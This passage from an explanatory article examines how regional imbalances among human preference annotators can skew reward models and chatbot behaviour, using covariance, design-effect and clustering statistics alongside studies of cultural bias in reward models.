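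Local references also contribute to disagreement between countries. Lee and colleagues took some posts from an existing dataset with a largely American outlook and collected others from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Pairs of countries agreed on about 80% of the first set and 76% of the second. When the researchers examined 400 disputed posts, they most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by personal opinions on divisive topics. Some of the local posts also assumed knowledge that outsiders lacked. Disagreement over those posts is partly due to a difference in information, and a local annotator may be better placed to judge them.

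Preferences for answers that draw on local customs may also differ by region. In *PLURAL* (2026), people in India and Japan preferred answers from a model trained for cultural values over the original model's answers about 70% of the time. People in Brazil preferred them 58% of the time, which wasn't significantly above chance.

Other national effects depend on features of the text. *Who and What?* (2026) examined how annotators' characteristics combine with the wording of what they read. One effect, which linked Egyptian annotators to the number of abusive words, appeared in only one half of the annotators. A regional difference found in one group of annotators may therefore not appear in another group from the same places.

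These results suggest that regional differences will be largest for prompts about contested social groups, local politics and customs, and humour that relies on shared knowledge. For productivity tips or general writing help, people in different regions probably look for similar values, although the uneven popularity of Llama's default answer shows that they can differ in other ways. None of these studies compares countries on mathematics or programming, where annotators can often check which answer is right. Location probably matters less for those prompts, except where it affects annotators' expertise.

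### Distance on a map

Differences between countries amount to spatial autocorrelation only if they depend on how far apart the countries are, and the evidence for that is thin and mixed. Annotators from Australia and Britain agreed on what counts as hate speech more often than those from any other pair of countries, although the two are on opposite sides of the world.

Lee and colleagues also compared agreement with an index of cultural distance, which measures how much two countries' norms differ. Culturally more distant countries agreed less often, with a correlation of −0.66. But five countries make only ten pairs, and each country appears in four of them, so the reported p-value of 0.039 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

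*From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) offers some evidence that both kinds of nearness matter. It surveyed people in seven countries about using AI for emotional support, so it measured attitudes to a use of AI rather than choices between answers. Germany, France and Spain did not differ significantly from one another, but Britain resembled the United States more than it resembled its European neighbours, and the Netherlands scored lower than the countries around it. An analyst who counted only bordering countries as neighbours would find some of this pattern but miss the similarity between Britain and the United States.

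## How does a regional skew among annotators reach the reward model?

A reward model learns the average preference of its annotators, so if one region supplies too many of them, its scores shift towards the preferences of people there. The size of this effect in real reward models is much less certain. Researchers have found that reward models match some groups' opinions better than others', but nobody appears to have traced these differences to where the annotators lived, and most of the differences have other plausible causes.

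### The average of the pool

In the six-region example, let s be a region's share of the annotators and p the share of its residents who prefer the direct answer. The share of comparisons that favour the direct answer is then

q = Σ s × p = 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.68 + 0.15 × 0.62 + 0.08 × 0.48 + 0.05 × 0.42 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.644

The loss on a single pair is smallest when the model predicts this share, q, exactly, which means scoring the direct answer log(q/(1 − q)) points higher. That gap is 0.59 for the pool, but it would be 0.20 for the whole population, where 55% prefer the direct answer. The reward model therefore puts the direct answer almost three times as far ahead as it should.

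The mistake is not detectable from the scores, because the model would learn the same gap if 64.4% of the residents of every region preferred the direct answer.

The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly here, but only because most of the population happens to prefer the direct answer. If support for that answer were 8 percentage points lower in every region, 47% of the population and 56% of the annotators would prefer it, and the reward model would wrongly rank it first.

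A real network fits many pairs at once, so it won't reach this gap exactly. It might learn from this pair to favor directness in general, even on prompts nobody in the pool has seen, or comparisons on other prompts might offset this pair's effect.

### When uneven recruitment causes an error

Uneven recruitment is harmless unless it lines up with preferences. To see this, divide each region's share of the annotators by its share of the population. Call the ratio w. It is 2.4 for region A, which supplies 40% of the annotators from a sixth of the people, and 0.12 for region F. The error in the pool's average is

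q − p̄ = Σ π × (w − 1) × (p − p̄)

where π is a region's share of the population and p̄ is the population's average preference, 0.55. The right-hand side is the covariance between w and p across regions, with each region weighted by its population. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high in the same places. The contributions are:

| Region | Over-recruitment (w) | Preference minus average | Contribution to error (percentage points) |
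|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.40 | +0.15 | +3.50 |
| B | 1.80 | +0.13 | +1.73 |
| C | 0.90 | +0.07 | −0.12 |
| D | 0.48 | −0.07 | +0.61 |
| E | 0.30 | −0.13 | +1.52 |
| F | 0.12 | −0.15 | +2.20 |
| Total | | | +9.44 |

Regions E and F together have only 70 annotators, but they account for well over a third of the error because so many of their residents are missing from the pool.

We can also write the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, one for recruitment and one for preference: 0.93 × 0.83 × 0.12 = 0.094. The covariance therefore depends as much on the correlation as on how uneven recruitment is. Suppose the same six counts were assigned to different regions, with 400 annotators in D, 300 in B, 150 in F, 80 in A, 50 in C and 20 in E. Recruitment would be just as uneven, but 55.1% of the pool would prefer the direct answer, which is almost exactly the true share.

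The covariance also varies from prompt to prompt. If every region agrees about which proof is correct, it is zero, however uneven the pool.

The covariance doesn't depend on which regions are neighbours, so rearranging the six regions on the map would leave the error at 9.4 points. But clustering makes a large error more likely. If we assigned the six counts to the regions at random, their correlation with preference would typically be about 0.45, positive or negative. With 100 regions it would be about 0.10, because chance matches and mismatches mostly cancel. They cancel much less when counts and preferences both vary smoothly across the map, because neighbouring regions then match or mismatch together. Arthur's maps of literacy and desertion in France resembled each other for this reason. If recruitment clusters in a few neighbouring countries and preferences also cluster, the error could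 therefore be sizeable even if neither influences the other.

### Why more comparisons don't help

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives a more general version of this result, which works with individuals instead of regions:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, random or not.

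If each of the six regions has a million residents, the 1,000 annotators are one in 6,000 of the population, and the correlation ρ is only about 0.0025, which is enough to produce the whole 9.4-point error. A simple random sample of about 27 residents would be as accurate, on average, as these 1,000 annotators.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as answers from a simple random sample of 400.

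Collecting more comparisons raises f and shrinks the identity's middle term, but this reduces the error only if ρ stays the same. If a developer recruits 100,000 annotators in the same regional proportions, the middle term falls to about a tenth of its old value and ρ rises tenfold, so the error stays at 9.4 points. Meanwhile, the standard error falls from about 1.5 points to 0.15, so the developer becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

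The regional calculation in the table assumes that annotators are typical of their regions. If they aren't, the error in the identity has a second part, the covariance between recruitment and preference within regions. For example, fluent English speakers on Prolific may differ from their neighbours, and balancing the regions would not remove that part of the error. The identity also assumes that the recorded answers reflect annotators' own preferences. If an office trains its staff to reject evasive answers, the resulting error is additional to any that ρ describes.

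### How optimisation can enlarge the gap

The reward model's error affects the chatbot because developers train the chatbot to earn high scores. They usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives the standard solution, in which the ideal chatbot multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. An extra score of c therefore multiplies an answer's odds by exp(c/β), so even modest score differences can change the chatbot's behaviour a lot when β is small.

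Suppose the original chatbot gives the direct and the hedged answer equally often. After full optimisation, it would give the direct answer this often:

| Penalty strength β | With accurate scores (gap 0.20) | With skewed scores (gap 0.59) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 99.7% |

Part of this is the aggregation problem, since even accurate scores would lead the chatbot to give the majority's answer 88% of the time when 55% of people prefer it. The skew does the most harm when it reverses the ranking. In the version of the example where 47% of the population and 56% of the annotators prefer the direct answer, a chatbot trained with β = 0.1 would give that answer 23% of the time under accurate scores and 93% of the time under skewed ones.

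Real training stops short of this ideal, so Ferrara and colleagues tested what happens in practice. They signed each answer in a set of comparisons with a name whose first part suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted, four on each pair. They were set up to favour women's names and names common among Black Americans, except that a third leaned the other way on race. When two answers differed only in the name, the one with a name from the favoured racial group still won about 67% of the votes. A small Qwen model signed with such a name 52% of the time before training and 99% of the time after training directly on the votes with DPO. Its share of women's names rose from 50% to 96%, and a larger Llama model changed by similar amounts.

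Amplification isn't automatic, however. Ferrara and colleagues also used real annotators, who favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting (such as headings and bullet points) about equally. DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, an increase of a third. But it raised the share of formatted answers by only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the variation between training runs.

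The method in *BA-DPO* estimates a separate bias for each annotator and keeps it out of the chatbot. In the experiment with signatures, it removed 81–95% of the shift. However, *BA-DPO* proves that while votes can show how much more one annotator favours a feature than another does, they can't show how much of the preference that everyone shares is bias. Comparisons from a single country therefore can't reveal a taste the whole country shares. If annotators from two countries judge the same pairs, we can estimate the difference between the countries, but deciding which level to aim for still requires a target population.

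None of these simulated annotators had a location. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a closer analogue of a skewed pool by varying whose opinions a model learned from and keeping everything else fixed. It used US survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, defined by party, education or religion, disagreed. Across 11 training sets, one group's share of the examples rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. All three language models trained this way exaggerated the imbalance on the questions covered in training. For instance, when one group's opinions made up 70% of the examples, a model would side with that group on more than 70% of the questions where it took a side. On questions outside the training set, the models shifted in the same direction but by less, so a skew can spread to topics that nobody annotated.

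The training method mattered more than the model or the type of group. Ending training with DPO or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers, strongly exaggerated the imbalance. Ending with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question, exaggerated it least. The exaggeration was also weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

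A skew can also persist after further training on balanced data. When Liu, Xu and colleagues used DPO with a balanced set to train models that already favoured one group, the models' preferences changed little. Models with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of examples from the opposing group. A second round of SFT on balanced data did restore equal treatment. Depending on how they train, developers who discover a regional skew may therefore need to do more than add a balanced batch of comparisons at the end.

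### Opinions measured in reward models

The best-known geographic pattern comes from the reward model Starling. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. They had Starling score each of 181 countries as an answer, and reversed the order for questions about something bad. For the roughly 20 countries in Gallup's polls of US adults, Starling's ranking correlated with American opinion at 0.93 in 2017 and 0.85 in 2023.

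GPT-4 made the comparisons in Starling's training data, which contained no direct human judgements, so this is not direct evidence of American annotators' influence. Such views may have come from GPT-4's own annotators, its training text, or both. The polls also don't show that the ranking is distinctively American. People in many other countries might also have put Britain, Canada and Japan near the top and Afghanistan and North Korea at the bottom, and across all 181 countries, Starling ranked Morocco first.

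The skew also did not reach the chatbot. A language model trained with Starling's scores ranked countries much as other models built on the same base did, and its ranking correlated poorly with Starling's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that this is because questions about countries rarely came up in training. A reward model's regional preference, even a strong one, need not affect a chatbot if the training prompts never involve it.

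Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans on 493 survey questions. Elle used each model to score every possible answer, converted the scores into probabilities, and measured how close these were to each group's answers. The overall closeness of the match depended mainly on the model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people in the American South and people with less formal education.

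That doesn't resemble any annotator pool that developers have described. The pattern may arise because a reward model that scores all the answers about equally yields nearly equal probabilities, which best match groups whose opinions are evenly divided. The models' poor match with people who hold extreme political views is consistent with this explanation. Without information about the annotators, we can't tell how much of the pattern comes from them.

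Another approach is to check how well an existing reward model predicts people's choices in different countries, as Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) did with PRISM participants in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*. A general-purpose OpenAssistant model predicted 64% of choices correctly in South Africa and 63% in Israel, but 57% in New Zealand and 52% in Mexico, where guessing would give 50%. Differences in English or in closeness to the United States don't explain that order well. The test groups were also tiny. PRISM had 77 participants from New Zealand, and the researchers set aside about 15% of each country's participants for testing, so the New Zealand figure probably reflects about a dozen people.

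Dialect allows a more controlled test, although it is a social difference here rather than a regional one. *Rejected Dialects* used rules to translate existing comparisons into African American Language. The accuracy of 17 reward models fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the original texts higher than the translations. On pairs written by people, however, six models significantly favoured the mainstream version and nine favoured the African American one, so unnatural translations may account for some of the bias. *Rejected Dialects* suggests that the dialect's scarcity in preference data partly explains the lower accuracy. This explanation concerns the language of the answers, and the paper did not measure the annotators' own backgrounds.

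Good performance on standard tests doesn't rule out such problems. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but favour some stereotypes about gender and occupation, and that a model's benchmark rank didn't predict its gender and occupation bias.

### What reward models inherit

A reward model gets some of its values from the language model it is built on, not only from annotators. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Google's Gemma to words about relationships. When the same developer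 trained a Llama-based model and a Gemma-based model on the same preference data, the first ranked "Freedom" highest and the second ranked "Love" highest.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that wasn't enough when they used Alibaba's Qwen as a base. HelpSteer3, by comparison, has about 40,000 samples. The study didn't look at regional preferences, which might need more or less data.

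There is some evidence that the preferences a reward model inherits from its base model are linked to language. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that a Qwen-based reward model scored answers most consistently across languages when the prompt was in Chinese, while models based on Llama and Gemma tended to be most consistent with English prompts. The paper attributes this to the languages in the base models' pretraining text, but this explanation is a hypothesis based on a few models, which also differed in their preference data.

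Two reward models can be compared for annotator skew only if they share a base model. Otherwise, a difference between one trained on American annotators' choices and one trained on Indian annotators' choices could come from their base models.

### Are "the humans" the cause?

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that the important changes come after pretraining. For each of seven companies, they compared a base model, which had only learned to predict text, with the chat model the company made from it. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The main results came from 31 scenarios in which the models usually reversed their choice when asked which country had acted less justifiably.

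The researchers measured how much each model favoured China in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. All three Western chat models (Llama, Gemma and the French company Mistral's model) had moved against China relative to their bases, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Three of the four Chinese ones had moved towards it:

| Chinese model | Change from base to chat | Chat model's final position |
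|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | +3.06 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 | +1.36 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.72 |

Six of the seven models moved in the direction one might expect from the developer's region. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided, either way, would happen 12.5% of the time. A test that accounts for the size of the changes gives a p-value of 0.032. GLM's base model behaved unlike the others and may already have been through some chat training. Without it, the count is five of six, and a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 22% of the time.

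Of the seven, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and its result depends on how the question is asked. When it could explain its reasoning before choosing, its preference for China fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its actual choices split almost evenly. The regional label is also imprecise, since Mistral's chat model disfavoured France when prompted in English and favoured it only when prompted in French.

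The larger problem is attributing a preference to human annotators because it appears after the base model. Bladon and Bent didn't examine who the annotators were. Between the base and the chat model, a company may write example answers, train on another model's output, set rules for political questions, and collect preferences from annotators or AI judges. Any of these steps could introduce a preference for a country, deliberately or as a side effect. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't separate the steps. They also can't rule out that the base models already had preferences that their test didn't reveal.

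Ryan and colleagues' results count against annotators as the main explanation. Of the four chat models they examined, only Llama 2 Chat was trained on human comparisons; the other three were trained on GPT-4's judgements. All four became closer to US opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. The Llama 2 base model's agreement with Nigerians was 2.5 percentage points higher than with Americans, whereas the chat model's agreement with Americans was 3.5 points higher than with Nigerians. Since the models trained on GPT-4's judgements shifted in a similar way, human annotators at the comparison stage don't seem to be necessary for such a shift.

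Some of the change happens during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before the model is trained on preference comparisons. In another test by Ryan and colleagues, models had to guess a secret word from a transcript of people playing a guessing game. SFT improved one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Training on preferences afterwards had a much smaller effect.

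Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about opinions in *Value Drifts*. They tracked the positions of Llama and Qwen models on topics such as immigration throughout training. In one model, SFT on real ChatGPT conversations quickly raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Preference training usually had smaller effects, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express similar values, but one method raised support on questions about climate change by 0.20. When the researchers built comparisons whose answers clearly differed in values, preference training changed the models' positions.

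A skewed pool can therefore pass on a regional preference only when the answers it compares differ in the relevant way.

Some developers release copies of a model from each stage of training, which makes it possible to see when a bias appears. Results so far vary with the bias and the model. All of the following come from the OLMo family of open models:

- In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a score for stereotypes about nationality barely changed in a small model, from 0.565 after SFT to 0.579 after DPO.
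- *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that the most deeply rooted biases mostly came from the original training on text. But the overall share of biased results kept rising, from 36% after SFT to 46% after DPO and 52% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
- *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found a preference for harmless options that appeared abruptly at the DPO stage in one version of a model. It didn't appear in another version, whose DPO comparisons ranked the quality of reasoning instead of chat answers.

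The last result is the clearest sign that comparisons can create a preference, and that the choice of what to compare matters. But none of the three studies measured favouritism towards countries or varied where the annotators came from. To establish that annotators cause a regional skew, someone would have to train copies of the same base model on the same pairs of answers, with the pairs judged by annotators in a different region for each copy.

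## How much information do clustered annotators provide?

Ten thousand comparisons may provide no more information than 2,000 independent ones if annotators who work together tend to make similar choices. This clustering makes estimates of the average preference less certain, but doesn't by itself bias them as a skewed pool of annotators would. Researchers have begun to measure how consistent one person's choices are, but apparently haven't begun to measure how similar choices are among annotators at the same work site.

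### From 10,000 comparisons to about 2,000

Suppose 50 work sites supply 200 comparisons each, and we want to know how often annotators choose the more direct of two answers. If the choices were independent and the true share were near 50%, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±1 percentage point. But annotators at one site may share a supervisor, an instruction sheet and a local culture, which can make their choices similar. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variance that lies between sites, which equals the correlation between two choices made at the same site.

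If a two-way choice averages 50%, even a value of 0.02 would put a typical site's true share about 7 points above or below that average. The variance of such a choice is 0.25, so the variance between sites would be 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.07.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every pair. In a site with m comparisons, each comparison has m − 1 companions, and each companion adds ρ times the variance of a single choice. The variance of the average therefore grows by a factor that the survey statistician Leslie Kish named the design effect:

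design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98

Dividing 10,000 by 4.98 gives an effective sample size of about 2,000. The confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of 4.98, from 1 point to about 2.2 points on either side.

Collecting more comparisons at the same sites adds little information. Ten times as many would raise the effective sample size only to about 2,440, and it could never exceed 50/0.02 = 2,500. Spreading the original 10,000 comparisons over 500 similar sites would raise it to about 7,200.

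The formula accounts only for differences between sites. If every site taught its staff to reject evasive answers, the sites would agree and ρ would be close to zero. The formula would then treat all 10,000 comparisons as independent, even though they all contained the same error.

### Annotators within sites within countries

Preference data usually have several layers, with comparisons nested within annotators, annotators within sites, and sites within countries. We can give each kind of pair its own correlation and add up the contributions. Suppose the 50 sites lie in five countries, with ten sites in each, and every site has ten annotators who make 20 comparisons each. The correlations here are invented:

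| What two comparisons share | Correlation | Such partners per comparison | Added to design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 |
| Site, but not annotator | 0.02 | 180 | 3.60 |
| Country, but not site | 0.005 | 1,800 | 9.00 |
| None of these | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |

The design effect is now 14.55 and the effective sample size is about 690. The weakest correlation reduces the effective sample size the most because it applies to the most pairs.

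Correlations also weaken with each broader layer in real data. In the 21-country study of offensive comments, the variance shares imply a correlation of about 0.43 between one person's ratings of different comments, 0.036 between ratings by two people in the same country, and 0.007 between ratings by people in different countries of the same region.

Borders are a crude measure of nearness, however. In this nested model, towns on either side of a border have nothing in common, while towns at opposite ends of India are as alike as any other two Indian towns. We can avoid this by making the correlation depend on distance:

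design effect = 1 + (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ρ(dᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of comparisons, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the locations of comparisons i and j, and ρ(d) usually falls as distance grows. If ρ is constant within a site and zero between sites, and each site has the same number of comparisons, this reduces to Kish's formula. Standard errors for clustered data are usually calculated similarly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version for tests of language models that sums over every pair of questions in the same cluster. In real examples, its standard errors were up to three times as large as the unadjusted ones.

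In the example of six regions in a row, suppose chance influences, such as a local news story, create a correlation of 0.02 between choices in the same region. If the regions had equal numbers of annotators, the design effect would be 4.3. With the uneven numbers in the table, it is 6.6, so the 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. If the correlation also extends to other regions, halving with each step along the row, the design effect is 11.5 and the equivalent number is about 87.

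### Has anyone measured the correlation?

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, provides the best figures for individual annotators. The study brought back 530 participants from 52 countries, who each compared four versions of a Llama model in four conversations. The intraclass correlation by person was 0.23 for ratings on a 100-point scale. Part of that correlation comes from differences in how people use the scale, which don't affect their choices.

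Choices showed weaker correlations. One version of the model used a prompt with information about the participant. The correlation was 0.17 for whether participants ranked this version first after a full conversation, and 0.06 for whether they chose its opening answer. These figures are on the underlying scale of a logistic model. The correlations between the choices themselves would be about half as large, roughly 0.09 and 0.03.

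Such correlations matter more when each person makes more comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report a median of 67 comparisons per annotator in Community Alignment, compared with 19 in PRISM. If everyone made 67 comparisons, the design effect would be about 7 with the higher correlation and 3 with the lower one. The problem could be worse in HH-RLHF, where about 20 people had produced 80% of the data at one point. If those 20 contributed equally, the effective sample size could not exceed about 1,000 at a correlation of 0.03, or 350 at 0.09, however many comparisons the dataset contained. But the PRISM-X participants repeatedly judged the same four models, and the correlation may differ for other contrasts, such as long and short answers.

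People from the same part of the world appear to resemble one another much less. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight datasets of safety ratings that recorded each rater's demographics and country. It grouped countries into cultural zones, which are not strictly geographical (the Latin American zone includes the Philippines). Adding the zone to a statistical model reduced the unexplained variance between raters by 5% on average, but by only 1.4% in PRISM. If about a quarter of PRISM's total variance is between people, as it was for ratings in PRISM-X, zones account for roughly 0.3% of the total.

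Even a correlation of 0.003 could matter when the clusters are whole countries. Community Alignment has about 47,000 comparisons per country, so this correlation would imply a design effect of about 140 and reduce the effective sample size from 233,319 to about 1,700. This applies only if the five countries are treated as a sample from a larger set, such as all countries. If the target population is the people of those five countries, the differences between countries are part of what is being estimated and add no uncertainty.

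A low average may also hide prompts on which regions differ strongly. In most of the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues could test, about 10% of items would probably be called unsafe by raters from only one of four cultural groups. With a stricter cut-off, the figure was about 3%.

For work sites, only assumed correlations are available. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200, making one comparison each, would be worth about 48 independent annotators at a correlation of 0.1, and 25 at 0.2. They chose these values for illustration because nobody had measured the true correlation, and no estimate by site appears to have been published since their paper's release in September 2026.

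If stressful conditions change what annotators reward, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize, preferences would drift during long sessions, and many annotators' choices would shift together after a change in their instructions or in the amount of distressing material. Testing this requires timestamps, annotator identifiers and work histories, which companies rarely release. Their proposed pilot study uses public models instead. It would compare the emotional style of answers to 200 prompts at three stages of one model's training. This could show whether their measures of style work, but not whether annotators' working conditions caused a difference. It also wouldn't estimate the intraclass correlation.

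### How ignoring clusters misleads

A reanalysis in *Who and What?* shows how easily repeated judgements can pass for independent evidence. The dataset has about 13,000 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are, from only 262 annotators. An earlier analysis had allowed for differences between comments but not between annotators. In that model, 14 of 16 demographic effects were statistically significant. The reanalysis added random effects for annotators, which give each person their own baseline drawn from a common distribution, and none of the 16 remained significant:

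| Annotator group | Effect before | Effect after | Standard error before | Standard error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.045 | 0.160 |
| Hispanic or Latino | −0.406 | −0.397 | 0.078 | 0.279 |
| Aged 25–29 | −0.300 | −0.297 | 0.045 | 0.159 |

The estimated effects barely changed, but the standard errors became about 3.6 times as large, a design effect of nearly 13. With about 50 ratings per person, that implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.24, close to the figure for ratings in PRISM-X.

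The study had too few annotators to rule out demographic effects. For people aged 25 to 29, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to +0.02, so a large effect is still possible. The same applies to regions, because an annotator's country stays the same however many comparisons they make, so 1,000 comparisons from each of ten people in Kenya still sample only ten Kenyans.

A ranking of AI models can be unreliable when it relies on very few annotators. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated emoji summaries that eight language models wrote for 290 sentences. A conventional test across sentences found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When the researchers treated the three people as a sample of possible annotators, no pair differed significantly. Dropping one annotator changed which model ranked first in two of three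 cases. The researchers estimate that they would need 27 annotators to reach a conventional standard of reliability with the same sentences, and that no number of sentences would be enough with only three annotators.

This problem isn't confined to rating scales, because the annotators also disagreed about which models were better, and such disagreements remain in preference data.

Clustering can also make some comparisons more precise. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), language models answered 120 prompts 20 times each, and the 2,400 answers were worth only 407 independent ones for comparing groups of prompts. But differences between models were easier to detect because every model answered every prompt, so each prompt's difficulty affected them all. Similarly, if developers test two reward models on the same annotators' choices, much of the effect of what the annotators have in common cancels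 out when they compare the results.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove clustering either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied Kish's formula to nine AI judges from seven model families and found that shared errors made them worth about two independent judges. The formula then implies an average correlation of around 0.4 between their errors.

### Resampling whole clusters

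The bootstrap is a common way to calculate a confidence interval. An analyst draws a random sample from the data with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the analyst draws individual comparisons, the bootstrap treats them as independent and the interval is too narrow. For the 50 work sites, the analyst should instead draw 50 sites with replacement and keep every comparison from each. A site might then appear twice in one sample and not at all in the next, which imitates how the mix of sites could have differed if the developer had hired different vendors.

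Resampling annotators accounts for correlation among one person's judgments, but not for correlation between annotators who share a supervisor. Resampling sites does not account for tastes shared across a country. If nearby sites resemble each other, the analyst should resample blocks of neighbouring sites.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, used simulated texts to compare two ways of resampling data clustered by writer. One resamples individuals and keeps all their texts, while the other also resamples each individual's texts. The second gave more accurate intervals when individuals had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when they had written only a few.

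Large clusters such as countries are a harder problem because there are so few of them. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 clusters as a standard minimum for the usual correction to standard errors. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8–12% of the time. Five countries are far below that minimum, and the bootstrap doesn't solve this, since five countries provide little information about how much countries in general vary.

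Another option is to model the layers directly. Liu and colleagues connect preference training to established statistical models that add random effects to paired comparisons. Five countries would again be too few, since Saakyan and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a random effect with fewer than six groups is hard to estimate well.

### Testing on regions left out of training

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. If they choose these at random, almost every annotator and site will appear in both the training and test data. A model that has learned one office's habits will predict that office's held-out choices well. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, notes that performance measures cannot detect an error present in both the training and test data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about reward models tested on the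 annotators who trained them.

In the six-region example, a reward model trained on the pool scores the direct answer higher and would be about 64% accurate on a random test set. A developer could instead train the model on annotators from A, B and C and test it on residents of D, E and F. It would still score the direct answer higher, but it would predict only 43% of choices correctly, which is worse than guessing.

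Holding out one region at a time is a weaker test when preferences vary smoothly across regions, because neighbouring regions remain in the training data. Holding out a block of neighbouring regions better measures how the model would perform far from its annotators. The developer should also keep all data from each vendor and each annotator on one side of the split, since a vendor's offices may follow the same instructions even when they are far apart.

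A drop in accuracy on a held-out region is hard to interpret on its own, because people there may have written harder prompts or may disagree more with one another. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) provides a useful comparison, although between datasets instead of regions. A scoring rule fitted to Community Alignment predicted 70.5% of its held-out choices, whereas one fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8%. The gap of nearly 11 points can't be attributed to the annotators alone, because the datasets also contain different prompts and answers. The Community Alignment data were also split by conversational turn and not by person, so testing on familiar annotators probably raised the higher figure. A cleaner test would have annotators in every region judge the same pairs, and compare a model trained elsewhere with one trained on other annotators from the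 held-out region.

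## How is spatial autocorrelation measured in preference data?

To measure spatial autocorrelation, an analyst chooses a number to describe each region, decides which regions count as neighbours, calculates how similar neighbours are, and checks how often shuffling the values randomly among regions makes neighbours as similar. A map of the results shows where the similarity lies. Choosing what to map and which regions count as neighbours is harder than the arithmetic, and these choices can change the result considerably. Public preference data contain few regions with enough annotators, which limits what any of these measures can detect.

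### What to put on the map

The simplest quantity to map is a preference share, the fraction of a region's annotators who chose one answer over another. This works well if everyone judged the same pair, as in the six-region example. In most datasets, people judge different pairs, and "answer 1" and "answer 2" are arbitrary labels. The analyst must then pick a feature, such as directness or length, and map how often each region's annotators chose the answer with more of it. If people choose among four answers, as in the YouGov survey, each region has four shares that add up to 1. *Reyes's I* (2025) extends Moran's I to this kind of data.

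Raw shares also depend on what people asked about, which differed between regions in PRISM. One remedy is to map residuals. The analyst fits a model that predicts each choice from the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's traits. The analyst then subtracts the predicted probability from the actual choice (1 for the more direct answer, 0 for the other) and averages the differences by region. An average residual of +0.05 means that people in the region chose the more direct answer 5 percentage points more often than the model predicted.

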